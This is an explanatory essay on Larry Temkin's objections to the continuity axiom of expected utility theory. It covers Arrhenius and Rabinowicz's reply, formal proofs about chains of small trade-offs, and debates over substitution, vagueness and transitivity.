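# Larry Temkin's "Worries about Continuity, Expected Utility Theory, and Practical Reasoning"

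## The continuity axiom and Temkin's cases against it

In "Worries about Continuity, Expected Utility Theory, and Practical Reasoning", published in *Exploring Practical Philosophy* (Egonsson, Josefsson and colleagues 2001), Larry Temkin criticizes the continuity axiom. The axiom is one of the assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It implies that any catastrophe is worth risking for a trivial gain if the risk is small enough. Temkin denies that rationality could require this. He also argues that rejecting it creates a problem, because a series of small trade-offs that each look sensible seems to lead to the large one he rejects. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) reply in detail in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*.

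### Lotteries, utilities and axioms

Decision theorists call an option a lottery when chance settles its outcome. The lottery (A, p, Z) gives outcome A with probability p and outcome Z with probability 1 − p. An outcome can be a sum of money, a holiday, a death or another lottery. Each outcome is assigned a number called its utility. Most contemporary theorists read utility as a measure of how strongly a person prefers the outcome, though some read it as a measure of how good the outcome is. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For (A, p, Z) it is p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(Z). The only rule of expected utility theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

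A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first option is better. But if the numbers record only an order, we could replace the 5 with a 10, which would raise the second option's average to 5 and make it the better one.

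In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to assign numbers to a person's options that represent more than the order in which the person ranks them. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top.

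The method presupposes that people's preferences have a certain structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit the expected utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes or lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
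- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with A as a prize is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than Z, then some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes (A, p, Z) exactly as good as B.

They also assumed that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery you get by multiplying out the probabilities. Temkin uses a principle related to independence, the substitution of equivalents, on which replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize or lottery leaves the lottery's value unchanged.

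Continuity is what guarantees that the adjusting in the holiday example ever comes to a stop. Suppose it failed for some A, B and Z, so that B was better than every lottery on A and Z, even one with a 99.9999% chance of A. Give A the utility 1 and Z the utility 0. The lottery (A, p, Z) then has expected utility p. B has to score higher than 0.9, higher than 0.999, and higher than every other number below 1. But B is worse than A, so it also has to score less than 1. No real number does both. With continuity in place, every outcome gets a position on a single real-valued scale, and any outcome on that scale can be traded against any other at some probability. (Infinite utilities, or goods ranked in strict tiers, are ways of doing without such a scale.)

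### One more dollar a year

Temkin asks the reader to picture a series of yearly incomes, each received for life. The best is $1,000,001, and each one after it is a dollar less, down to $0. Each step is tiny, but the last income is a disaster.

This series yields two kinds of choice. In an easy case, the possible loss is small. A person with $1,000,000 a year might swap it for a lottery that gives either $1,000,001 or $999,999. This should trouble nobody, since some chance of gaining a dollar will make up for the risk of losing one. In an extreme case, the possible gain is just as small but the loss is enormous. The same person would give up $1,000,000 for a lottery that gives either $1,000,001 or $0. Temkin thinks someone so well off may reasonably judge that no chance of an extra dollar is worth even the smallest risk of ruin. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that this judgement goes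 further than denying continuity. Continuity would fail if no lottery were exactly as good as the sure $1,000,000, but Temkin's judgement implies that no lottery is as good or better unless it delivers the extra dollar with certainty.

Temkin adds two caveats. A guaranteed million is an idealisation, because no outcome in real life is certain. The person in the example also chooses only once, with no prospect of facing the same gamble again.

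The general objection is much older than the essay. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* has a version in which the bad outcome is death, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz remark that practically every textbook since has mentioned the objection. Temkin refers to Peter Vallentyne's 1993 discussion of John Broome's *Weighing Goods*. Incomes have an advantage over death as an example because they come in steps. Someone who refuses to risk a life for ten dollars may think that lives and dollars are different kinds of thing. That explanation is less readily available when both ends of the series are sums of money connected by a million one-dollar steps.

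### How small a risk would do?

Suppose first that utility is linear in dollars, so that each dollar of yearly income is worth as much as any other. The sure income then has utility 1,000,000, and the lottery has expected utility p × 1,000,001, since the $0 prize contributes nothing. The two are equal when p is 1,000,000/1,000,001, which leaves a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of getting $0. If that chance is any lower, a person who follows expected utility theory takes the gamble.

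The obvious response is that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli made the point in 1738 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, in which a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. The more sharply a person's utility function flattens as income rises, the more cautious the person is about gambling with money. This is how expected utility theory treats ordinary risk aversion, and one might hope that Temkin's judgement is just an example of it.

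For any utility function, the largest acceptable risk of ruin equals the utility gained from the extra dollar divided by the difference in utility between $1,000,001 and $0. Bending the utility curve makes this fraction smaller, but it stays above zero as long as the extra dollar is worth anything. The table gives this risk for four functions, where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The last column indicates roughly how cautious each person is in a more familiar gamble.

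| Utility of a yearly income of x dollars | Risk of $0 at which the gamble for one more dollar breaks even | Sure income exactly as good as a coin toss between $1,000,001 and $0 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 in 1,000,001 | $500,000.50 |
| ln(1 + x) | about 1 in 13.8 million | about $999 |
| 1 − e^(−x/10,000) | about 1 in 3 × 10^47 | about $6,900 |
| 1 − e^(−x/400) | about 1 in 2 × 10^1088 | about $277 |

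The person in the bottom row comes close enough to Temkin's judgement for any practical purpose, but has some very odd preferences. This person prefers a guaranteed $300 a year to an even chance of a million. Worse, the curve is so flat at the top that this person would not give up the sure million for any higher income, even a billion dollars a year, if doing so carried a risk of 1 in 10^1000. Somebody who shares Temkin's reaction to the single dollar may be happy to run that risk for the billion. Their objection was that one dollar is too little to stake everything on, whereas a steeper curve implies that nothing above a million is worth having. So risk aversion gives the wrong explanation as well as the wrong threshold, which on Temkin's view should be zero.

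### Banknotes, seat belts and other replies

Defenders of continuity often answer that people take such gambles all the time. They cross busy roads for a bargain, or drive without bothering to fasten their seat belt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people say they would not risk their life for $10, however small the chance of death, yet they would presumably cross the street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped.

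The risks are real, and some are larger than the one in the calculation above. American Medical News (2007) reported an estimate that taking aspirin daily to prevent heart disease and cancer causes 10.4 deaths per 100,000 person-years among 50-year-old men, about the same as driving a car. That is roughly 1 in 9,600 a year, or 1 in 3.5 million a day. An average driver reaches a one-in-a-million risk of death in under four days.

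But aspirin and driving are poor examples of an extreme case, because their benefits are not trivial. Joshua Cohen, the study's lead author, remarked that people put up with the risks because of the benefits. The man who takes aspirin accepts one risk of death to reduce another. The dropped banknote is a better example, but a defender of Temkin has other replies to it. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that people who take risks of this kind may not think of the possible catastrophe, in which case their behaviour is little evidence of how they would weigh it.

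Temkin's first caveat offers a further way out only to someone who gives up independence. A pedestrian who leaves the note in the road might still die that afternoon, so nobody on a pavement ever chooses between a sure B and a gamble. But suppose that both options carry the same background risk of death, and that picking up the note adds a little more. Under the usual strong form of independence, we should ignore whatever two options have in common. Anyone who accepts this, and who prefers a sure B to every gamble on A and death, must still prefer B when the same background risk is mixed into both sides, and so must leave the note in the road. To refuse the idealised gamble and still cross the street for small change, one has to give certainty a special importance, which is incompatible with independence.

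Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer the everyday cases differently. They grant that many of us take such risks, but ask whether people who refuse them, because they judge the risks not worth taking, are being unreasonable. Continuity, taken as a requirement of rationality, implies that a rational person must accept a risk of ruin for a dollar if the risk is small enough, so refusing at every level of risk is a mistake. Observing what sensible people do can support the claim that a rational person may accept such a risk, but it would take a further argument to show that a rational person must.

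The same distinction answers Michael Resnik's reply, in a 1987 textbook, that it may well be reasonable to run a very small risk of the large loss, say 1 in 10^1000, for a small improvement. If eight billion people each took that gamble once a second for a trillion years, the chance that even one of them would suffer the loss would still be less than 1 in 10^970. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concede that Resnik may be right about those who accept the gamble, but repeat that the issue is whether those who refuse it must be unreasonable. Their point is fair, but Resnik's number still weakens Temkin's case somewhat, because Temkin's judgement covers every probability, however small, and people probably have no intuition about 1 in 10^1000 beyond their intuition about small risks in general.

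Magnus Jiborn gave Arrhenius and Rabinowicz a reply about repeated gambles that they call challenging. A person with a yearly income of $1,000,000 might be offered a million gambles in a row, each adding one dollar to that income at a 1 in a trillion risk of ruin. Taking them all would raise the income to $2,000,000, with a total risk of ruin of only about 1 in a million. Someone who refuses every gamble therefore gives up a doubled income to avoid a risk that drivers run every few days. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest in response that a single decision is not necessarily irrational just because it belongs to a general policy that would be irrational to adopt.

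This answer seems right for a choice that really comes only once, and it fits Temkin's second caveat. It also fits critics' objection to a familiar defence of expected utility theory. According to that defence, maximising expected utility is a good policy because, over a long run of similar gambles, average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. The objection, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, and it is unclear why facts about endless repetition should govern such choices. Picking an income for life is a choice of this kind.

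Temkin's position is harder to defend when the gambles actually come in a series. Someone who shares his judgement can consistently want the whole package, since a million extra dollars is not a trivial gain. But each gamble risks ruin for one dollar, so a person who considers them one at a time turns down every one and never gets the package. To get it, they have to commit in advance to accepting every gamble, then stick to that policy through a million choices that each look wrong at the time.

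Alastair Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used the everyday cases to argue that we *rightly* accept tiny risks of death for convenience. This is a claim about what people ought to think, so it can't be dismissed as a report of careless habits. It doesn't count against the claim that refusing is rationally permissible, since accepting and refusing could both be permissible. But the anti-continuity judgement can also be a claim about value, that keeping the million is better than any of the gambles, whoever is choosing. On that reading, people who accept a gamble of this kind choose the worse option. If Norcross is right that they choose well, then any of his cases that really are extreme count against the judgement. Stefánsson avoids this difficulty by treating the judgement as a statement about preferences, true of some people and false of others, and then asking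 separately whether such preferences are rational. That approach is enough for Temkin's complaint that rationality cannot *require* the gamble.

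## From small trade-offs to the large one: the argument and its proof

Temkin argues that someone who shares his reaction to the extra dollar can't treat it as an exception by keeping expected utility theory for ordinary gambles and dropping continuity only where the possible loss is enormous. The ordinary gambles form a chain that leads to the terrible one, and the other axioms make it hard to accept all the ordinary gambles and still refuse the terrible one.

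### Four principles in conflict

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz present Temkin's argument as a conflict between four principles: the substitution of equivalents, transitivity, the anti-continuity judgement about extreme cases, and continuity for easy cases. The last means that a large enough chance of a small improvement makes up for the risk of a small loss.

Continuity for easy cases, applied to the yearly incomes, amounts to a million claims. The first is that some lottery on $1,000,001 and $999,999 is exactly as good as a sure $1,000,000. The next is that some lottery on $1,000,000 and $999,998 is exactly as good as a sure $999,999, and so on, down to the claim that some lottery on $2 and $0 is exactly as good as a sure $1.

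Substitution and transitivity link these claims. The lottery that is as good as the sure million has a worse prize of $999,999. That prize is as good as a second lottery, whose worse prize is $999,998. By substitution, we can replace the $999,999 with this second lottery without changing the value of the whole. By transitivity, the sure million is exactly as good as the resulting two-stage gamble, whose worst prize is $999,998. We can replace the $999,998 in the same way, and so on. Each replacement lowers the worst prize by a dollar and makes it less likely. After enough replacements, the sure million is as good as a gamble that could leave the person with nothing and could at best bring one extra dollar.

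If this reasoning is right, the four principles cannot all be true. Someone who wants to keep the rest of the theory therefore cannot reject continuity only in the extreme case, because the rest of the theory implies that continuity holds there too.

### Temkin's equations

Temkin's own proof uses numbers where the sketch above uses lotteries. Number the incomes from the top, so that o1 is $1,000,001, o2 is $1,000,000, o3 is $999,999 and o4 is $999,998. Write V(x) for the value of an outcome or lottery x. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, Temkin takes continuity for easy cases to mean that there are probabilities p and q for which:

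V(o2) = pV(o1) + (1 − p)V(o3)

V(o3) = qV(o2) + (1 − q)V(o4)

He then replaces V(o3) in the upper equation with the right-hand side of the lower one:

V(o2) = pV(o1) + (1 − p)[qV(o2) + (1 − q)V(o4)]

V(o4) has now replaced V(o3), and the substitutions can continue down the series until V($0) appears with a weight greater than zero. If p and q are both 1/2, for example, we can collect the V(o2) terms on the left and get V(o2) = 2/3 × V(o1) + 1/3 × V(o4). A sure million is then worth the same as a million with a two-in-three chance of gaining a dollar and a one-in-three chance of losing two.

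The trouble is that these equations already contain what Temkin wants to derive. To write them down, he has to assume that every outcome and lottery has a value that is a real number, with better things getting higher numbers. He also has to assume that the value of a lottery is its expected value. But anyone who grants both assumptions can prove continuity in one line, with no series of incomes at all. Whenever V(A) is greater than V(B) and V(B) is greater than V(Z), set

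p = (V(B) − V(Z)) / (V(A) − V(Z))

and the lottery (A, p, Z) has exactly the value of B. If the three values are 10, 7 and 2, for instance, p is 5/8. It makes no difference whether Z is slightly worse than B or a catastrophe. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the use of expected utility theory in a proof of one of its own axioms "worse than question-begging".

The mistake is easy to miss because Temkin writes the equations only for neighbouring incomes, where hardly anyone would dispute that a suitable p exists. He says that "most of us will accept" this. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that his wording suggests a person might not accept it, whereas for real numbers the existence of such a p is a matter of arithmetic. The people Temkin is writing about can't accept the equations at all, since no real-valued V can represent their ranking of lotteries.

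The proof makes no real use of the substitution of equivalents either. Temkin introduces it, roughly, as the rule that we may swap x and y in a formula if x = y, and compares it to a basic principle of logic and mathematics. This rule lets him exchange one side of an equation for the other, but it is about expressions that stand for the same thing, while the axiom he needs is about different prizes that are equally good. A holiday in Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam aren't the same thing, even for a person who finds them equally attractive. Whether we can exchange one for the other inside a larger gamble without affecting that gamble's value is a substantive question.

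### A proof without numbers

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz repair the argument by going back to the lotteries. Their version uses only the relation "exactly as good as", written ≈, without assigning values or taking averages.

Take five outcomes a, b, c, d and e, each better than the next. Continuity for neighbours in the series supplies three probabilities p, p′ and p″, all strictly between 0 and 1. The proof then runs as follows:

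1. b ≈ (a, p, c), by continuity.
2. c ≈ (b, p′, d), by continuity.
3. d ≈ (c, p″, e), by continuity.
4. (b, p′, d) ≈ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)). Line 3 gives a lottery exactly as good as d, and substitution allows us to put it in d's place.
5. c ≈ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)), by transitivity from lines 2 and 4.
6. (a, p, c) ≈ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))). This is substitution again, with the lottery from line 5 in place of c.
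7. b ≈ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))), by transitivity from lines 1 and 6.

So b, the second-best outcome, is exactly as good as a lottery that could end in e, the worst outcome. To end up with e, a person has to miss a, then b, then c, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″). This is above zero because p, p′ and p″ are all below 1.

For example, let the utilities of a to e be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, though the proof doesn't depend on these numbers. Each outcome between the top and the bottom is then halfway between its neighbours, so every probability in the proof is 1/2 and the lottery in line 7 is a series of coin tosses. Heads on the first toss wins a, and tails leads to a second toss. Heads on the second toss wins b, and tails leads to a third, which gives c on heads and e on tails. The chances are therefore 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b, 1/8 for c and 1/8 for e. The average utility is 2 +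 3/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 3, which is the utility of b.

The same ideas work for longer series. Suppose the result holds for every series of some length, and add one more outcome at the top. The old second-best outcome is now third-best, and by assumption it is exactly as good as some lottery with a risk of the worst outcome. By continuity, the new second-best outcome is exactly as good as a lottery on its two neighbours. Replacing the lower neighbour with the first lottery introduces the risk of the worst outcome. Each step multiplies that risk by a number between 0 and 1, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero in a finite series.

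Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a second proof that works from the top down. It starts with b ≈ (a, p, c), replaces c with (b, p′, d), and then replaces d, now inside a nested lottery, with (c, p″, e). It reaches the same final lottery through different swaps. Line 6 replaces a fairly good outcome with a gamble that could end in disaster, whereas the top-down proof only ever replaces an outcome with a gamble on its immediate neighbours. The top-down proof requires substitution at any depth inside a compound lottery, but they show that this follows from applying the ordinary principle repeatedly.

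The theorem needs transitivity only for "exactly as good as", not the full axiom. A philosopher therefore can't avoid its conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive while still holding that two things exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other.

The proof also doesn't assume that the steps are small. It works for any finite descending series in which continuity holds between neighbours. Peter Vallentyne asked Arrhenius and Rabinowicz why they bothered with such a general theorem, and they answered that they wanted to keep vague notions like "slightly worse" out of the proof. Step size matters only to whether we should believe the premise. In a series of just three outcomes, $1,000,001, $1,000,000 and $0, continuity for neighbours is the claim in dispute, so we learn nothing from the theorem. In the series of one-dollar steps, every instance of the premise looks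 easy to accept.

### From a compound lottery to a simple one

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge that they haven't quite derived continuity for the extreme case. Continuity would require b to be exactly as good as a simple lottery on a and e, but the lottery in line 7 can also result in b or c. In Temkin's equations we could move an unwanted term to the other side, but substitution of equivalents doesn't allow a similar step with lotteries.

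They still consider their result just as counterintuitive, because the best prize is only slightly better than b and there is still a risk of disaster. Independence, which is a stronger axiom than substitution, makes the conflict explicit. If we replace the prizes b and c in the coin-toss example with a, which is better than both, independence implies that the lottery gets no worse, so (a, 7/8, e) is at least as good as b. Temkin judged that no such lottery is at least as good as b.

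Karsten Klint Jensen closed the remaining gap in 2012 with a stronger result, which ends in a simple lottery. His proof keeps the same top prize throughout. Suppose that b ≈ (a, p, c) and that c ≈ (a, q, d). Substitution and transitivity give b ≈ (a, p, (a, q, d)). This lottery has two stages but only two possible outcomes. A person gets d only by missing a twice, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and otherwise gets a, with probability p + q − pq. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery we get by multiplying out the probabilities. On that assumption, b ≈ (a, p + q − pq, d). Repeating the step extends the result to e, and then to the end of any finite series.

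In the five-outcome example, b ≈ (a, 1/2, c), c ≈ (a, 1/3, d) and d ≈ (a, 1/4, e). Combining the first two probabilities gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 2/3, and combining that with 1/4 gives 3/4. So b is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of e, which again has an average utility of 3.

This argument requires a slightly stronger form of continuity for easy cases, because the lottery that matches c is on a and d, and a is two steps above c. Further down the series, the possible gain becomes very large, but the possible loss is always a single step. A case is easy because the loss is this small, and a bigger prize should only make the risk more attractive. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that Temkin argues for a principle of this kind before he gives his proof. His principle allows the better prize to be much better than the sure outcome, so long as the worse prize is only slightly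 worse. However, it requires only that some lottery be at least as good as the sure outcome, while the proof needs one exactly as good.

### A million tails in a row

For someone who values every dollar of income equally, each income in Temkin's series is halfway between its neighbours, so the compound lottery of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz is again a series of coin tosses. Heads on the first toss pays $1,000,001 a year, and each further toss needed to get heads lowers the income by a dollar. Only a million tails in a row leads to $0. The chance of ending up with less than $999,982 is about one in a million. So the lottery that is supposed to be as shocking as a gamble with ruin looks in practice like a bet over a few dollars.

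Jensen's simple lottery can carry just as small a risk. Suppose that at every level of income, an even chance of $1,000,001 exactly makes up for an even chance of losing one dollar. Then q is 1/2 at each of the million steps from $1,000,000 down to $0, and the proof makes the gamble acceptable only at a risk of 2^−1,000,000. That is about 10^−301,030, far smaller than Resnik's 1 in 10^1000.

A person with these preferences is absurdly cautious near the bottom of the series, where they would value a guaranteed $1 a year exactly as much as a coin toss between $1,000,001 and nothing. Most people with a dollar a year would accept far worse odds, which would make the acceptable risk of ruin larger. For the person who values every dollar equally, the acceptable chances of losing a dollar are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 1,000,000/1,000,001. Their product is 1 in 1,000,001, the same threshold as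 in the direct calculation.

The theorem therefore establishes that some risk of ruin is acceptable, but sets no lower limit on that risk. This is enough to contradict Temkin's judgement that no risk is acceptable. But someone who refuses the gamble at a risk of one in a trillion, or 1 in 10^1000, and would take it at some still smaller risk, can keep all the axioms of expected utility theory. That person will probably never face a choice in which they and Temkin's millionaire would act differently.

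## Which premise should be given up

Someone who refuses the gamble at every level of risk has to reject at least one premise of the argument. They can deny that small steps ever lead from comfort to disaster, or they can give up substitution, transitivity, or continuity in easy cases.

### Can small steps lead to disaster?

Suppose that a comfortable life is infinitely better than a disastrous one. If a small step always lowers value by a finite amount, no finite number of small steps can lead from the first to the second. Any finite series from comfort to disaster must then contain at least one step that only looks small, and continuity in easy cases doesn't apply to that step. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that Temkin never considers this solution, although it has been known for many years.

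A related proposal gives some goods lexical priority over others, so that any difference in the more important good outweighs every difference in the less important one. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If survival has lexical priority over income, no sum of money makes up for a death. And if only losses of income count as slight, no series of slight losses ends in death.

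Neither proposal fits Temkin's series very well. The series contains only incomes, so at one of its million steps, losing a dollar would have to be infinitely bad. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that an income stands for many things, such as food, housing and travel, but they doubt that any of these has lexical priority over the others. Most people would eat slightly worse food to get a much better home.

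Even when the more important good is all or nothing, as survival is, lexical priority gives strange results under risk, because the probability of survival can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, one job might pay $20,000 a year, and another $1,000,000 with an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of death. Someone who gives survival lexical priority must take the first job, however much the second pays, because the first offers a slightly better chance of survival.

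Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with this structure are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The choice between the jobs illustrates the absurd demands. A defender could let survival take priority only when the risk of death exceeds some threshold. But a person who treated ruin this way would accept Temkin's gamble once the risk fell below the threshold, whereas Temkin judges that no risk is low enough.

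Lexical priority also goes further than that judgement requires, because it forbids risking ruin even for a billion dollars a year.

### Substitution and the value of safety

The substitution of equivalents is controversial as a principle about equally good prizes, rather than a rule of logic, though Temkin calls it "difficult to deny". The best-known objections go back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953.

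Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example modelled on Allais's. Suppose a person finds a sure $1,000 exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. The gamble pays $2,700 on average, but the $1,000 is safe. Now suppose the person gets the chosen option only if a coin lands heads. The $1,000 becomes a 50% chance of $1,000, and the gamble becomes a 45% chance of $3,000. Substitution implies that these are also equally good. But the $1,000 is no longer safe, so the person may well prefer the 45% chance of $3,000.

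Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think a more general objection to substitution is too quick. It relies on the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so replacing one part with an equally good one can change the value of the whole. But the parts of an ordinary whole exist together and can affect one another, whereas a person who wins one prize in a lottery doesn't get the others. Examples like Allais's need a subtler explanation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the possibilities of winning the prizes do exist together, so the $1,000 is no longer safe when getting nothing is also possible.

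This is unlikely to help Temkin's millionaire. The person in the example cares about safety because $3,000 and nothing are so far apart. The top-down proof replaces an income only with a gamble on its two neighbours, for example $500,000 with a gamble on $500,001 and $499,999, and a person who makes that exchange gives up hardly any safety. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that such replacements may be questionable in some less obvious way. They also point out that if we accept substitution only for gambles on neighbours, we probably can't derive that the same replacements are allowed deep inside a compound lottery, so the proof would have to assume that separately.

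They then reach the unwelcome conclusion without using substitution at all. Their second theorem has two premises. One extends continuity in easy cases to lotteries: when a slight worsening leads from x to y and another leads from y to z, some lottery on x and z is exactly as good as y, even if z is itself a lottery. The other is that if one thing is slightly worse than x, anything exactly as good as that thing is also slightly worse than x. For five outcomes a to e, each slightly worse than the one before, the proof runs as follows:

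1. d ≈ (c, p, e), by continuity. Call this lottery L.
2. L is slightly worse than c, because d is slightly worse than c and L is exactly as good as d.
3. c ≈ (b, q, L), by extended continuity. Call this lottery M.
4. M is slightly worse than b, because c is slightly worse than b and M is exactly as good as c.
5. b ≈ (a, r, M), by extended continuity again.

M can end in L, and L can end in e, so b is exactly as good as a gamble that risks disaster.

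Giving up substitution is therefore not enough. But extended continuity is harder to accept than the original premise. The worst outcome in an easy case is a small loss, whereas a lottery like M, in a long series, can end in ruin. Such a lottery counts as slightly worse than b only because of its overall value. Someone who thinks that no chance of an extra dollar makes up for a risk of ruin has an obvious reason to reject step 5.

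### Satisfactory lives and heaps of sand

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that the mistake lies in continuity for easy cases, even in its original form. Suppose that $30,000 a year is just enough for a satisfactory life, and that someone guaranteed this amount could exchange it for a lottery between $30,001 and $29,999. They could lose only a dollar, but without that dollar their life would not be satisfactory. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it may not be irrational to refuse this lottery whatever the odds. One such refusal is enough to break the chain that leads from the million to nothing.

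Peter Vallentyne's objection to them is that such a small difference can't rationally matter so much, whatever line it crosses. They reply that people judge lives as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, as well as comparing them with one another. If the line is exact, Vallentyne's objection seems stronger than their reply, because the person would have to turn down a nearly certain dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing a dollar.

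But there is no exact dollar at which a life becomes satisfactory, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use this vagueness to explain why the premise is so persuasive. They compare it to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, but if that were true of every grain, a single grain would still be a heap. We find the principle plausible because we can't point to a grain for which it is definitely false. Similarly, we can't point to a dollar at which continuity definitely fails, but this doesn't mean that it holds for every dollar. According to supervaluationism, a well-known theory of vagueness, it is even definitely true that continuity fails somewhere, because it fails somewhere on every acceptable way of drawing the line.

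It may seem arbitrary for continuity to fail at one dollar rather than the next, but everyone who shares Temkin's judgement and accepts the easy cases faces a similar problem. They think a millionaire should risk dropping to $999,999 for an extra dollar if the odds are good enough, but should not risk dropping to $0 at any odds. So somewhere in between there must be two incomes a dollar apart where the risk is worth taking at some odds for the higher income but at none for the lower. Rejecting substitution or transitivity doesn't prevent this. Temkin's own judgement therefore already has the structure of the heap paradox, which makes the diagnosis more credible.

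### Torture and mosquito bites

The 2001 essay leaves the impression that transitivity is the premise to give up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call giving it up a "desperate measure" and don't discuss it further. Temkin had been criticising transitivity since 1987, and he collected and revised his arguments in his 2012 book, *Rethinking the Good*. Many of them are spectrum arguments, which move by small, individually plausible steps from one end of a series to a seemingly false conclusion about the other end.

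Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, gives an example in which a person will live for a very long time with fifteen mosquito bites a month. In the first version, the person also suffers two years of excruciating torture. In the second, the pain is slightly milder but lasts two, three or five times as long, which seems worse. Each further version has milder but longer pain and seems worse than the one before, until the pain amounts to one extra mosquito bite a month for much of the person's life. Transitivity then implies that the life with the extra bites is worse than the life with the torture. Temkin has put these questions to thousands of people and estimates that well over 95% accept the comparisons between each version and the next, and that well over 95% also think the life with the extra bites is better than the life with the torture.

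The argument about incomes works the same way. People accept a trade-off between adjacent options in a sequence but refuse the same kind of trade-off between the first and last options. Transitivity implies that if they accept every adjacent trade-off, they must also accept the one between the first and last.

Temkin no longer says that such cases refute transitivity, and describes his earlier claims as "too strong". He now thinks the cases show a conflict between several very plausible principles, and he compares himself to a juggler who has to let one of his valuable balls drop but keeps reaching to save whichever one is falling. Giving up transitivity would mean rejecting or substantially revising expected utility theory and much of economics. It would also undermine a common way of making decisions. Someone choosing between seven cars can compare two, discard the worse one and go on to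 the next, finding the best in six comparisons. If "better than" is not transitive, one of the discarded cars may be better than the winner.

Expected utility theory depends on transitivity, which is one reason people have for keeping that premise, so Temkin turns to the theory in chapter 8 of the 2012 book. According to Voorhoeve's *Vaulting Intuition* (2013), Temkin challenges two of the theory's other axioms, completeness and continuity. His example against continuity is close to the one in the essay, except that the millionaire's life is long and healthy and the worst outcome is a short life in poverty.

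Voorhoeve is sympathetic to the criticism of completeness but has two replies to the criticism of continuity. The first is that running a risk can make a person anxious. The better prize then comes with a period of anxiety as well as an extra dollar, so it may be worse than the sure million, and a person who refuses the gamble for this reason doesn't violate continuity. This explains some refusals, but we can remove the anxiety by supposing that we are choosing for a friend who is asleep and will never learn about the gamble. Risking the friend's livelihood for a dollar a year seems no better. The second reply, that people have a poor grasp of extremely small probabilities, is more serious, and it also applies to Resnik's probability of 1 in 10^1000.

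Voorhoeve also doubts the judgements in the pain example. Psychologists have found that when two options are similar in one respect, people give that respect too little weight. Neighbouring pains have a similar intensity, so people probably pay too much attention to how long they last. Temkin had asked whether Voorhoeve would choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. Voorhoeve answers that if the duration doubles at every step, the series will end with a mild pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. The duration passes that age after 33 doublings, when the pain is still at −564. The income series doesn't have this problem, because every income in it could belong to a life of normal length.

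Temkin's critics have compared his spectrum arguments to the heap paradox too, and he devotes a chapter of *Rethinking the Good* to answering them. Richard Kraut, reviewing the book, judges the answer completely successful. He explains that we have no reason to reject a plausible principle about pain or illness just because one hair can make the difference between being bald and not being bald. A critic needs a separate reason to think the principle is false. Teruji Thomas, in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (2021), agrees that spectrum arguments differ formally from heap arguments, but argues that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis. For the incomes, at least, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz offer a separate reason: the importance of having a satisfactory life.

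### How "better than" could run in a circle

Temkin explains possible failures of transitivity with the Essentially Comparative View. On this view, the considerations that matter for judging an outcome can vary with the alternative it is compared to. Duration might matter much more when we compare two similar pains than when we compare torture with mosquito bites. On the opposing Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome then has its own degree of goodness, and transitivity follows.

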